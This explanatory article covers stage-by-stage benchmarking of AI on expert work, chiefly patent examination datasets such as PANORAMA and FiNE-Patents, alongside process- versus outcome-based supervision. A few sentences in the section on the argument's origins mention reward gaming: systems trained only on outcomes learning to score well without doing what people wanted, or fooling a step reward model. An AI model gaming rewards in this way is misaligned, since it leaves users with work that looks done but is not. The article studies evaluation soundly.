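# Testing AI on expert work stage by stage: the case for measuring each step as well as the result

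## What it means to test expert work stage by stage

A benchmark for artificial intelligence is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the system's output. When the tasks come from a profession, the score often depends only on the final result, such as whether the system named the right disease, reached the right decision or handed in a usable document. Such *outcome scores* are easy to understand, and the final result is usually what the client is paying for. But most expert work is done in steps, each of which uses the result of the one before, and an outcome score alone doesn't show which steps the system does well. Some researchers have therefore begun to score the steps separately.

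### The patent examiner's work

Patent examination is a convenient example because patent offices publish the paperwork. *PatRe* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of examiners' decisions and applicants' replies, reports that the US office received 475,223 applications in 2025 and had 837,928 waiting, and that a first response took 20.5 months. This backlog is a practical reason to want machine help and to know how good it is.

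In an invented case, someone applies for a patent on a bicycle lamp that dims itself when a sensor picks up the headlights of an oncoming car. The examiner starts with the *claim*, the sentence in the application that defines what the applicant wants protected. Reading it takes work, because the examiner has to decide, for example, whether "dims" includes switching off. Knappich, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) note in *PEDANTIC* that ambiguity in a claim is among the most common reasons for rejection in the United States.

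Next the examiner searches for *prior art*, the earlier publications to compare with the claim, and finds the passages that matter, since a relevant patent may run to many pages and mention a light sensor in only one paragraph. The examiner then makes two legal judgments. A claim lacks *novelty* if a single earlier document already describes everything in it. It fails on *non-obviousness* if no single document does, but a person skilled in the field would have found the invention an obvious step from what was already public, often by combining documents. For example, an old patent on self-dimming car headlamps and a catalogue of bicycle lamps might together be enough. Finally the examiner writes the *office action*, which gives the decision and the reasons for it, and sends it to the applicant, who can argue back, amend the claim or appeal.

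A *stage* is a part of such a process with its own input, its own product and its own standard of correctness. The search is a stage because it takes a claim and produces a list of documents, which is good if it contains the documents that bear on the claim. "Thinking hard about the invention" doesn't qualify, because it leaves nothing to check. A *stage test* is a benchmark task that scores one stage separately. How to divide a process into stages is partly a matter of choice. The account above has five stages, while *PANORAMA* (Lim, Nam and colleagues, 2025) turns the same process into three tests.

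### What the score compares

A stage test needs something to compare the product with. For the search, this is usually an *answer key*, a record of the stage's correct answers, which test builders mostly take from what human experts did. *Novel or Not?* (2026), a typical case, contains 1,000 examination tasks. Its key consists of the 2,946 patents and 178 scientific papers that US examiners cited in their first office actions. The AI has to find these documents in collections of about a million patents and 52,000 papers. It sees the application as first filed, because the claims in a granted patent have often changed in response to the objections under test.

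An answer key built from patent examiners' citations is useful because the decisions behind it had legal force and nobody wrote them for a benchmark. But the key records only what one examiner cited, which may not be everything an examiner could properly have cited. A system that finds an equally damaging patent may therefore get no credit for it.

The office action as a piece of writing has no such answer key, since two good examiners would word it differently. For this kind of work, test builders use a *rubric*, a list of separately scored criteria. Wang and colleagues score each office action from 1 to 10 on soundness, clarity, constructiveness, completeness and legal style. They use a *model judge*, a language model that scores another model's work, in this case Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. A benchmark can require a piece of work to meet every criterion, average the scores across criteria,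 or give some criteria negative weight so that a harmful passage lowers the total. The same document can look excellent or useless depending on which method is used.

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Work Agents*, an October 2026 survey of AI systems that carry out digital work, discuss all these choices and warn that a model judge's scores depend on the criteria, the evidence and the judge, and "are not objective fact". They also sort benchmarks into four levels, according to the object on which final acceptance rests:

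- **Answer.** The result is a text, number or label. One benchmark has the AI query a company's customer records but scores only the answer it submits. In patent work this would be the word "reject".
- **Artifact.** The result is a file that the AI made or changed. A test of scientific programming runs each program and checks its output. The patent equivalent is the office action itself.
- **Environment state.** The result is the condition of a website, application or database afterwards. One office-work test compares five databases with the correct end state and counts unwanted changes. For an examiner this might mean that the right letter sits in the right case file and no other file has changed.
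- **Workflow.** The result is a delivery in several steps, and the check covers intermediate requirements as well as the end. One test of tool use lists events that must happen and events that must not, and gives zero for any of the forbidden ones.

Xu and colleagues observe that a correct answer does not establish that the operations behind it were correct. The same is true of artifacts and end states. A check on the end state alone would pass a *corrupt success*, a run that reaches the correct final state but breaks a rule or misstates a fact on the way. Only tests at the workflow level routinely check the steps a run took. Stage tests instead turn each step into a small task with its own result, so a test of the examiner's search may well be an answer-level test.

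### Reference inputs and carried-over inputs

After dividing the work into stages, the tester has to decide what input to give the AI at each one. With a *reference input*, the tester supplies the correct product of the earlier stages. The AI receives the documents and passages the examiner relied on and only has to judge the claim against them. If it fails, its judgment is at fault, because the tester supplied the correct search results. With a *carried-over input*, the AI's own earlier product goes into its next stage, errors included. If its search missed the headlamp patent, it has to judge the bicycle lamp without that patent.

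Reference inputs isolate one skill, while inputs carried over from earlier stages show how errors affect later work. Carried-over inputs are also closer to real use, especially in business projects like those in the benchmark DeliverBench, where each task builds on the last. Testing the same work both ways is more informative than testing it either way alone, as *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows. The study divides a laboratory's analysis into seven stages, starting with video of fruit flies and ending with a statistical test of whether stimulating certain neurons changes how the flies walk. Two coding agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex running GPT-5.4, attempted single stages and then the whole chain. The table gives their average scores over three trials on the last stage, the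 statistical comparison, where 1.0 is a pass.

| Agent | Last stage set as a task of its own | Whole chain, own earlier products | Whole chain, correct fly tracking supplied | Whole chain, correct inputs from all earlier stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.000 | 0.467 | 0.533 | 0.933 |
| Codex | 0.733 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.833 |

An outcome score alone would have suggested that neither agent can do the analysis. The right-hand column shows that both can do most of the last stage when given correct input. Their failures came from errors at several stages. Neither agent managed to track the flies in the video in any trial, but correcting that stage alone barely helped.

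Some stages got worse inside the long assignment even though their grading did not depend on earlier products, so carried-over inputs do not explain the whole drop. Claude Code's score for locating points on the flies' bodies, for example, fell from 1.376 to 0.702. Horstmann and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of following a long set of instructions. Nearly half of the model files that the agents submitted for two of the stages broke the required format, which did not happen when the same stages were run alone. Comparing isolated stages with a complete run therefore mixes the effect of inherited errors with the difficulty of managing a long assignment, and only swapping the inputs within the long run separates the two. The study ran only three trials on one pipeline, and both models have since had successors, but the method can be applied to other work.

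### Why five good stages can make a mediocre examiner

Simple arithmetic shows how far stage scores and outcome scores can drift apart. The numbers in this calculation are invented. Suppose an AI gets each of the examiner's five stages right 95% of the time. If the whole examination counts as correct only when every stage is, the success rate is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77.

Five stages that each look nearly finished give an examination that goes wrong almost one time in four.

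The calculation makes two doubtful assumptions. The first is that errors are independent, so that a mistake in the search doesn't change the chance of a mistake in the judgment. In practice, an application that is hard at one stage is probably hard at the others. The overall success rate would be 95% if the errors at every stage fell on the same 5% of applications, and 75% if no two errors fell on the same application. The calculated 77% is therefore close to the worst case.

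The formula also assumes that no later stage corrects an earlier mistake. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the same formula and two assumptions but draw an optimistic conclusion. The chance of an unbroken run drops below one half at the 14th step when each step is 95% reliable, and at the 69th when each is 99% reliable. A gain of four percentage points per step, which looks trivial on a test of single steps, therefore makes the achievable task about five times as long.

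Sinha and colleagues then tested models on a deliberately tedious task. The model gets a list of words with a number attached to each, and at every turn it must look up one word and add its number to a running total. Nearly every model did the first turn almost perfectly, yet within 15 turns even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, was getting fewer than half of its runs right. Planting mistakes in the record of earlier turns lowered accuracy on later turns further, though models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected. In a stage test, a low score on carried-over inputs can therefore arise because the input was wrong or because seeing its errors made the model more likely to make new errors in the rest of the work.

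Whether later stages repair an earlier error seems to depend on what information they receive. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, split arithmetic word problems into four stages (extract the facts, set up the sum, compute, format the answer) and planted a wrong result in the first. When each later stage received only the message from the stage before, three of the four models tested kept between 23% and 37% of the accuracy they had without the fault. When the later stages also received the original problem, the same three kept about 70%. The fourth model solved so few problems even without the fault that the fault did not measurably lower its accuracy. In a control experiment, replacing the words of the problem with blanks removed most of the benefit, so the gain came mainly from the content and not from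 a longer prompt.

*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) describes a chain of AI agents that research, analyse, write and review financial material. A check at the end of the chain only reduced the share of false claims that survived from 60.7% to 58.4%, because rewriting had already removed the information needed to check the original claims.

Both situations occur in patent examination. An examiner who misremembers a passage while drafting the office action can check the document again, but rereading the documents already found won't recover one that the search missed. Search errors therefore deserve more attention than drafting errors that occur at the same rate, but the multiplication above gives both the same weight.

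### Why a poor search can hide behind good decisions

The opposite case matters more for anyone reading an outcome score. Suppose the AI finds the right evidence in a share *q* of applications, and always decides correctly when it does. In the remaining applications it falls back on a default, say "reject", which happens to be right in a share *g* of them. Its outcome accuracy is then

*q* + (1 − *q*)*g*.

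In another invented example, the default answer is right 85% of the time (*g* = 0.85), as it might be in a collection where most applications end in rejection. An AI that finds the right evidence 30% of the time scores 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.85, or 89.5%. Doubling that rate to 60% raises its score to 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.85, or 94%, a gain of only four and a half points for doing the central part of the job twice as often. An AI that never finds anything would still score 85%. If the default were right only half the time, the same doubling would raise accuracy from 65% to 80%, so the small gain comes from the easy default rather than from outcome scores as such.

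It is also hard to infer from the final score how often a system found the evidence. A system that scores 90% found it in half the cases if *g* is 0.80, but in only one case out of six if *g* is 0.88. Few people who read a leaderboard know *g*, so they cannot tell these possibilities apart.

The results of Wang and colleagues partly fit this picture. They had ten models write office actions with no prior art, with the correct references, and with noisy search results that included some correct references. GPT-5-mini's decisions matched the examiner's in 51.4%, 50.0% and 52.7% of cases respectively, so the evidence made almost no difference. GPT-4o-mini, however, went from 24.4% to 43.3% when it received the correct references. Across the ten models, correct references raised decision accuracy for five and lowered it for five. But the share of the legal grounds in the model's office action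 that the examiner had also used, a finer measure, rose for all ten. The evidence improved the work of every model, but for half of them the decision score did not reflect this. Accuracy near 50% also shows that the formula is too optimistic. It assumes that the right evidence always leads to the right decision, but these models had the right evidence and still decided wrongly about half the time.

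### Where the argument came from

The preference for looking at steps comes from a debate about how to train AI rather than how to test it. In April 2022 the research organisation Ought published an essay in favour of supervising an AI's process instead of its outcomes. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) uses the example of a literature review, in which researchers clarify the question, search for studies, screen each one for relevance and bias, and combine what is left. People trust the result because they trust the steps, much as engineers expected a space telescope to unfold correctly before anyone had seen it do so. The essay gives two reasons for supervising an AI's process in the same way. For long-range work such as forecasting over decades, outcomes arrive too late to learn from. And a capable system that learns only from an outcome measure will eventually find ways to score well without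 doing what people wanted. Ought also conceded the main argument for training on outcomes, that on any single metric "you could almost always do better through end-to-end training".

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at the AI company DeepMind trained language models on school mathematics, some with feedback on the final answer only and some with feedback on the steps or with worked solutions to imitate. A model trained on answers alone and one that imitated worked solutions gave wrong answers at nearly the same rate, 23.5% and 22.3%. Human annotators then checked the solutions that had reached the correct answer. They found at least one bad step in 19.8% of those from the model trained on answers alone and 11.4% of those from the model that imitated worked solutions. The figure for the best model in the study was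 3.4%, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier work.

The case for stage tests grew out of those error rates, because two models with nearly the same outcome score differed in how often their reasoning was sound. The annotators often disagreed, however, and the 19.8% could be anywhere from 7.9% to 31.7%, depending on whether one or both of them had to object. The model with the 3.4% rate had imitated worked solutions and then trained against a *reward model*, a second model that scores solutions. The reward model had learned only from final answers, so the 3.4% did not come from feedback on steps in the strict sense. Uesato and colleagues were surprised to find that the reward model's scores agreed better with human judgments of the steps than with the answers it had learned from.

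Six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected 800,000 human labels on single steps of solutions to harder, competition-style mathematics problems (*Let's Verify Step by Step*, 2023). They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to pick the best of many attempted solutions to each test problem. Its picks were correct for 78.2% of the problems, clearly beating those of a reward model trained on final answers. One reason, they point out, is that checking only the answer gives full marks to a solution that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning, and the reward model learns from those marks.

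Later research has made step feedback easier to produce by generating the labels automatically, and has extended it from mathematics to agents that act in software. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) summarises this work and identifies its weak point, which is that a reward model for steps is itself a trained model, so a system in training can learn to get high scores from it without doing the steps properly. This risk is smaller in a test, as long as no system is trained on that test.

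In *AgentEval*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) applied the idea to evaluation rather than training. They recorded AI agents at work in customer service, data analysis and document processing, and had experts mark 195 steps as failures. A model judge that looked only at the final output caught 41% of them, partly by definition, because such a judge can notice an early failure only if it affects the final output. A judge that scored every step caught 67%, and the same judge with the same rubrics caught 89% when it also had a record of which steps fed into which. Across the full set of 450 cases, 63% of failing steps had inherited the failure from an earlier step, so a plain count of failed steps would greatly overstate the number of separate errors.

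## Patent examination split into three tests

Before researchers scored the stages of patent examination, they mostly tried to predict its result, whether the patent office would grant an application. *The Harvard USPTO Patent Dataset* (Suzgun, Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues, 2023) provides data for this purpose, with the original text of 4,518,263 applications filed at the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) between 2004 and 2018.

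No rejection of a US patent application is absolute, because the applicant can answer even a "final rejection" and reopen the case. Suzgun and colleagues therefore labeled an application accepted if the patent office had granted it, and rejected if the office had refused it at least once and the applicant had then abandoned it. A rejection in this sense probably depends on the applicant's persistence and budget as well as on the invention.

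Suzgun and colleagues then trained classifiers, programs that learn to sort texts into categories, on the abstracts or the claims. The test sets held equal numbers of accepted and rejected applications, so guessing would be right half the time. In the popular technical fields they report, no classifier was right more than 64% of the time. Simple word-counting methods did about as well as neural networks already trained on large amounts of text, and the researchers suspect that the networks also relied on individual words. The classifiers were given no prior art, so they could not assess novelty or non-obviousness and could at most learn the typical wording of successful applications.

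Lim and colleagues, who built PANORAMA, object that this kind of prediction skips the step-by-step evaluation that examiners carry out. An application in their collection has about 18 claims on average, and the examiner rules on each one. In 6,170 of the 8,143 applications, the first office action rejected every claim. But Lim and colleagues included only applications that the office eventually allowed, usually after the applicant had changed the claims, so a grant label would mark practically all of them "accepted". It would not record which document the examiner found, which passage mattered or which claim it defeated.

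### The records behind the tests

PANORAMA appeared in October 2025. Lim and colleagues started with 206,767 records of office actions from 2015 to 2024 and kept 3.9% of them. They dropped most of the others for technical reasons, such as missing text or files their software couldn't read, but some of the filtering affects what the tests measure. Every application in the collection succeeded without a final rejection, so the tests exclude applications that failed and those that succeeded only after a final rejection. The filtering also tended to remove applications whose examiners had cited foreign patents, because the American database often lacks the text of those patents.

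Examiners arrange their office actions in different ways. To turn them into an answer key, Lim and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o fill in a form for each claim. The form records whether the examiner rejected the claim, the legal ground, the patents and paragraphs cited, and the reasoning. The researchers told GPT-4o to leave out any reference without a patent number, so if an examiner combined a patent with a journal article, the form would list only the patent.

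Seven patent professionals checked the forms GPT-4o had completed for 100 applications containing 1,874 claims, and three of them reviewed each application. They saw each form beside the office action and corrected any errors. The forms matched the majority view of the reviewers on 92.5% of the claims. Nearly all the errors concerned the legal ground, which the last of the three tests scores.

The three reviewers also disagreed with one another on at least one entry for 32.55% of the claims. All three agreed in 91% of cases on whether the examiner had rejected the claim, but in only 75% on the legal ground and 70% on the cited patents. Agreement was probably easier because the reviewers were only reading what an examiner had already decided, with a completed form in front of them, rather than deciding whether an invention was new. Lim and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the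 office actions, which often don't make clear which patent or legal ground belongs to which claim.

### How one rejection becomes three questions

The paper's appendix doesn't follow a single claim through all the tests, but it prints part of one completed form. The rules for constructing the tests show how that form would be used. The invention is a power cord that detects leaking current and cuts the supply. The examiner rejected claim 1 for lack of novelty over an earlier application by an inventor named Williams, citing paragraphs 112 to 119 and one drawing. For claim 2, which adds a detail to claim 1, the examiner cited paragraphs 120 and 121 of the same application.

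In the document test, which Lim and colleagues call PAR4PC, the model receives the new application's title, abstract and claims, with one claim marked for analysis. It also receives the same parts of eight earlier patents and must pick the one or more that the examiner cited against the marked claim. Williams would be a *gold* option, meaning a correct answer. A patent that the examiner cited only against other claims of the same application would be *silver*, meaning relevant but not correct. The remaining options are *negative* and come from other applications in the same technical class with similar filing dates. Each of the 2,896 questions has at least one gold option and at most five gold and silver options combined.

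The paragraph test (PI4PC) has 3,402 questions. The model receives one claim, one document that the examiner cited against it, and five numbered paragraphs from that document, and picks the paragraph most relevant to the claim. For the power cord, one of paragraphs 112 to 119 would be gold, and paragraph 120 or 121 could be silver. The negatives are paragraphs that the examiner never cited. Some are next to the gold paragraph, and some use similar words for a different part of the invention, so paragraph 111 would be a natural negative. This makes the test harder to pass by matching words, but it also relies heavily on where the examiner happened to begin and end a citation.

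In the judgment test (NOC4PC), the model gets the claim, the cited documents' titles, abstracts and claims, and the paragraphs the examiner relied on. It decides whether the claim lacks novelty, is obvious or is allowable. The right answer for the power cord is "lacks novelty". Of the 2,884 claims in this test, examiners judged 834 to lack novelty, 1,453 to be obvious and 597 to be allowable.

In the document test, a model earns two points for each gold document it picks, and loses one for each negative it picks and one for each gold document it misses. Silver picks don't affect the score, and no question can score below zero. One sample question, on a cylinder liner for an engine, has two gold options, one silver and five negatives, so the maximum is four points. Picking both gold documents earns all four, with or without the silver one. Picking both plus one negative earns three, and picking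 only one gold document earns one.

The rule therefore favours generous selection. A model scores three points more for including a gold document than for missing it, and loses one point for including a negative, so adding any document with better than about a one-in-four chance of being gold raises its expected score. This is reasonable for a search, since an examiner would rather read an extra patent than miss the decisive one. But the score does not show how often a model picked exactly the right set.

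### Scores from an earlier generation of models

Lim and colleagues tested twelve models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Much stronger systems have since replaced all of them, so the results are weak evidence of what AI can do now. Ten of the models answered each question twice, once directly and once after writing out their reasoning. The other two, which were built for reasoning, answered only after writing out their reasoning.

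The table gives the best result on each test. The main score allows partial credit in the document and paragraph tests. In the judgment test, it is the *macro F1*, which weights the three verdicts equally, however often each occurs. "Exactly right" is the share of questions with a fully correct answer.

| Test | Main score, guessing | Main score, best prompted model | Exactly right, guessing | Exactly right, best prompted model |
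|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 5.6 | 77.3 (Gemma 3 12B) | 0.5% | 51.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Paragraphs | 27.1 | 63.3 (GPT-4o) | 19.8% | 56.1% (GPT-4o) |
| Judgment | 32.3 | 45.4 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 33.5% | 48.3% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |

In the document test, different models lead on the two measures. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, has the highest main score but found exactly the right set in only 30.7% of questions, because it often named extra patents. On questions with a single gold document, a model can score only if its answer includes that document. Gemma averaged 75.3 on these questions but got 44.4% exactly right, so in at least three out of ten it must have named the right patent along with others.

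The paper is inconsistent about the best score for direct answers on this test. In the text, the best score is 47.34, by Qwen2.5-32B, but in the summary table and the detailed results that model scores 68.94 and GPT-4o scores 47.34. The score of 77.3 for reasoned answers is the same throughout.

The overall figures also combine two kinds of rejection with very different results. When the examiner had rejected a claim for lack of novelty, which requires only one document, GPT-4o's direct answers picked exactly that document 79.8% of the time. For obviousness, where the examiner usually combines documents, no model found the exact set in more than 38.8% of cases. The paragraph test shows hardly any difference between the two, perhaps because it presents only one document at a time.

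Some very low scores can't be measuring knowledge of patents. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.00 on the paragraph test when it reasoned first, although blind guessing scores 27. The most likely explanation is that its answers did not follow the required format.

On the judgment test, several models gave almost the same verdict every time. Answering directly, Llama-3.1-8B recognised 99% of the claims that lacked novelty, 1% of the obvious ones and none of the allowable ones, the pattern expected if it labelled nearly every claim "not novel". GPT-4o did not apply a stable standard, because its bias changed with the prompt. When it answered directly, it was biased towards "obvious" and got 74% of the obvious claims and 9% of the allowable ones right. When it reasoned first, it was biased towards "allowable", and those figures became 24% and 72%.

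Macro F1 exposes this behaviour. For each verdict, it combines the share of claims deserving that verdict that received it from the model with the share of the model's uses of that verdict that were right. It then averages the three results. A program that always answered "obvious" would be right on 1,453 of 2,884 claims, or 50.4%, which is better than any prompted model managed, including Claude. Its macro F1 would be only 22.3, because it would score zero on the other two verdicts. Claude scored 45.4, about twice that, so it did tell the three kinds of claim apart to some extent.

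Lim and colleagues also trained three small models further on examples from the same records, a process called *fine-tuning*. The table compares the models' main scores before and after.

| Model | Documents | Paragraphs | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5 → 78.0 | 9.6 → 70.0 | 15.7 → 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.1 → 81.1 | 29.3 → 68.9 | 15.0 → 48.3 |
| EXAONE-3.5-7.8B | 0.0 → 82.9 | 44.6 → 65.8 | 15.0 → 51.7 |

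The paper gives Qwen's judgment score before training as 28.9 instead of 15.0, and it looks like the accuracy and macro F1 columns were mixed up. Qwen answered "not novel" every time, which made 28.9% of its verdicts right and gave it a macro F1 of 15.0.

After training, all three small models beat every larger prompted model on every test. Gains this large suggest that prompted models lost points partly because the questions were unfamiliar. Training can teach a model what examiners look for, but it can also teach the answer format and any patterns in how the test builders chose the options, and the scores do not show how much each contributed.

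### Whether judgment is the weak stage

Lim and colleagues conclude that language models are relatively good at finding the relevant documents and paragraphs but struggle to assess novelty and non-obviousness. The raw scores can't be compared directly, because the three tests use different scales and guessing produces a different score on each. A rough correction is to treat the guessing score as 0% and a perfect score as 100%, then see where the best model falls. On the main scores, it reaches 76% for finding documents, 50% for finding paragraphs and 19% for judging novelty and non-obviousness. When only exactly right answers count, the figures are 51%, 45% and 22%. Judgment is the weakest on both measures, but the apparent strength in finding documents depends heavily on the more generous main scoring.

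PANORAMA's results also depend on the size of the pool. Models choose among eight patents, at least one of which is certain to be right, so the task is closer to recognising a document than to searching for one. Some of the decoys may also be easy to rule out. In the sample question about the cylinder liner, one decoy is a patent on encrypting data, although decoys are supposed to come from the same technical class. In *Novel or Not?*, where models had to search about a million patents, the best one found less than half of the documents that examiners had cited. PANORAMA's results therefore support only the claim that the models of the time could often recognise a relevant patent when it was among the few they were given.

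The evidence that judgment is hard is somewhat better. The models worked from reference inputs, so a failed search cannot explain their wrong verdicts. The fine-tuned models had 136,211 training examples for judgment, more than twice as many as for either other test, and still scored only about 50. *Is It Novel and Why?* (Knappich, Hätty and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from a European dataset, where giving a model the passages cited by the examiner did not make its novelty verdicts more accurate.

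Spelling out the examiner's procedure didn't help much either. Lim and colleagues wrote prompts based on the USPTO's guidelines that led three models through the analysis step by step, for example by breaking the claim into numbered parts and comparing each with the prior art. In seven of nine comparisons, the models scored lower with these prompts than when they reasoned in their own way. GPT-4o's judgment score was one of the two exceptions, rising from 32.2 to 38.7. Lim and colleagues suspect their instructions were too simple, since no examiner helped write them.

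The judgment test, however, has its own problems, which could produce low scores even from a competent judge. The most serious concerns the allowable claims. The examiner had cited no paragraph against them, so Lim and colleagues paired each with one cited against another claim in the same application. This may make the question unrealistically easy, if the paragraph obviously has nothing to do with the claim, or misleading, if it covers most of the claim but omits the one feature that made it allowable. A model could also learn to spot the mismatch and answer "allowable" without assessing the invention. Knappich and colleagues found that even a classifier that saw only the claim text beat most of the prompted models on this test.

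The answer key for allowable claims has another weakness. GPT-4o filled in the forms with instructions to treat a claim as not rejected if the office action didn't mention it. But an examiner may leave out a claim either because they approved it or because they didn't consider it.

Some questions may also lack information needed to answer them. According to the body of the paper, the model receives the application's claims, but the prompt printed in the appendix includes only the claim under judgment. Many claims add a detail to an earlier one, as claim 2 of the power cord does. If the models received the prompt as printed, they had to judge such claims without the earlier text they depend on. And if an examiner found a claim obvious by combining a patent with a journal article, the model would have only half of the argument, because the article is missing.

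The score also counts all mistakes equally. Calling an obvious claim "not novel" lowers the score as much as calling it allowable, although after the first mistake the applicant still has to amend the claim or argue for it, and after the second a bad claim goes through. A system could confuse the two grounds for rejection quite often and still be useful as a first reader. The published scores don't show how often the models made each kind of mistake.

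Lim and colleagues supplied fresh reference inputs for each of the three tests instead of feeding each test's output into the next, so the results cannot show how much a weak search would worsen the judgment that follows.

A human score would be the most useful addition to these results. The seven professionals checked GPT-4o's transcription of the office actions but didn't take the tests, and Lim and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how hard the tasks are for experts. If experienced examiners, given the same claims and paragraphs, matched the recorded verdict 90% of the time, the gap between them and the models would mostly be one of skill. If they matched it only 60% of the time, much of the models' apparent weakness in judgment would come from the questions and the answer key, and better models could do little to correct that.

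## Why a correct patent decision says little about the examination

In PANORAMA's judgment test, the models started from paragraphs that an examiner had already chosen and only had to make the decision. Three benchmarks from 2026 cover more of the examiner's work. FiNE-Patents (May) requires a model to find the passages behind its decision. PatRe (also May) requires it to write the whole office action. PatEx-Bench (October) also requires it to search for the prior art. Each benchmark reports the accuracy of the decision alongside finer measures, so readers can check how much the decision reveals about the rest of the work.

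### Judging novelty without reading the prior art

Knappich and colleagues built FiNE-Patents from European search opinions, in which examiners at the European Patent Office set out their first objections to an application. When a claim lacks novelty, the examiner often copies it out and notes after each *feature* which paragraphs of an earlier document describe it. A feature is a single component, step or characteristic of the invention. For example, a claim to a method of sorting texts might have three features: splitting the text into small units, running a neural network on them, and turning its output into a category.

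The dataset contains 3,658 claims from computing, speech technology, data transmission and imaging. Half are novel claims that the office granted, typically after the applicant amended them. The other half lack novelty and are original claims that an examiner rejected. The model receives one claim and the full text of the closest earlier patent, about 11,700 words on average. It has to find the passages that disclose each feature, identify the new features, and decide whether the claim as a whole is novel.

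Comparing claims before and after amendment gives clear labels, but it also creates *shortcuts*, surface features of the test data that predict the right answer without the intended work. Applicants usually overcome a novelty objection by adding detail, so granted claims tend to be longer. Granted claims also had an average of 12.1 reference numerals, the bracketed numbers that link parts of the invention to the drawings, compared with 0.3 in original claims. A program could therefore have identified granted claims by counting numerals, without assessing novelty. Knappich and colleagues deleted the numerals and discarded more than half of the claims so that both groups had the same spread of lengths.

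They then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict novelty from the claim alone. Judging novelty properly requires comparing the claim with an earlier document, but BERT was still right on 75.2% of the test claims. The best large language model that did read the earlier patent, Qwen3.5-397B with several attempts combined, was right on 70.7%.

Knappich and colleagues trained a simpler classifier that they could inspect to find out what BERT might have picked up. The simpler classifier was right 66.3% of the time. Its most important inputs included words such as "wherein" and "characterized", which introduce restrictions, as well as the technical field, the number of features and the punctuation.

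Some of these clues are informative, since a narrower claim is more likely to be novel and an experienced examiner may well expect to reject a very short one. But they fail exactly when an examination is most needed, for example when a long claim full of "wherein" clauses repeats an earlier patent point by point. A classifier that relies on wording will probably label that claim novel.

Knappich and colleagues also built an *adversarial test set* to see whether other systems used the same shortcuts. They took the test claims that BERT had got wrong and removed some at random until half of the remaining claims were novel, which left 278. BERT scores zero on this set by construction, but any other system that relies on the same clues should also do badly. The simpler classifier dropped from 66.3% to 36.3%, well below guessing. The best language-model result dropped only from 70.7% to 67.5%,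 and the smaller Qwen3-30B rose slightly, from 61.4% to 62.2%. Neither of these last two changes means much, because with only 278 claims, chance can easily move a score by five points.

A more direct check supports the same conclusion. When the researchers withheld the earlier patent from Qwen3-30B, its accuracy fell from 61.4% to 53.7%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The language models' verdicts therefore depended on the prior art, although the models were less accurate than a classifier that ignored it.

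This resistance to shortcuts may have more to do with the set-up than with the models. Knappich and colleagues gave the language models no training examples, so the models could not learn that "wherein" goes with "novel" in this dataset. A language model fine-tuned on the same claims might learn this pattern just as BERT did.

That possibility affects the results from PANORAMA, where fine-tuning raised small models' judgment scores to about 50. Knappich and colleagues trained a claim-only classifier for that test, and it got a macro F1 of 41%, compared with 32.3 for guessing and 51.7 for the best fine-tuned model. Using only the wording of the claim, the classifier achieved nearly half of the fine-tuned model's advantage over guessing. PANORAMA's claims all come from the same point in the examination, so shortcuts can also occur in datasets that don't compare claims before and after amendment.

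### Examining the features one at a time

An obvious way to try to improve a model's novelty verdict is to make it work more like an examiner. Knappich and colleagues compared two procedures. In the simpler one, the model reads the claim and the earlier patent and gives all its answers at once. In the other, a program or the model splits the claim into features. The model then checks each feature separately against the whole earlier patent and uses its notes and the passages it found to give an overall verdict. The second procedure uses more than seven times as much input text as the first.

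The table shows the effect on two models. The answer key for new features is the text the applicant added before the patent was granted. *F1* combines the share of the text marked as new that is in the answer key with the share of the answer key that the model marked.

| Model and procedure | Finding new features (F1) | Claims called novel | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B, all at once | 44.7 | 50.8% | 69.1% |
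| Qwen3.5-397B, feature by feature | 59.7 | 30.2% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, all at once | 38.6 | 69.1% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, feature by feature | 53.7 | 88.5% | 57.9% |

Both models became much better at finding the new features but worse at the verdict. About half of the claims are novel, and by that measure the larger model became too strict and the smaller one far too lenient. It follows from the published figures that the smaller model called about 80% of the rejected claims novel.

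The leniency may arise because errors compound across a claim's features, as they do across the examiner's five stages. A claim lacks novelty only if the earlier patent discloses every feature, and a claim in this dataset has about six. If a model recognises each disclosed feature 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will recognise all six only 74% of the time, so it will wrongly find a new feature in about a quarter of the claims that contain nothing new. Knappich and colleagues computed the score for finding new features only on granted claims, where there usually is something new to find, so the score doesn't reflect this mistake.

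The larger model's strictness needs a different explanation. When it worked feature by feature, it marked on average 81.8% of the text that applicants had added, so it must have marked something as new in at least that share of the granted claims. Yet its overall results imply that it rated only about 43% of those claims novel. A single new feature makes a claim novel, so many of the model's verdicts contradicted its own findings. Some of the contradictions may come from features rated "partially disclosed", a middle category that doesn't settle whether the claim is novel. A fixed rule for turning feature ratings into a verdict would at least have made the two consistent.

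The notes seem to have caused part of the smaller model's drop in accuracy. In the feature-by-feature procedure, it scored 57.9% with the notes and 61.5% without them. Even when given the examiner's passages, it reached only 61.6%, so its main difficulty was probably deciding what the passages disclosed. Knappich and colleagues report no such test for the larger model.

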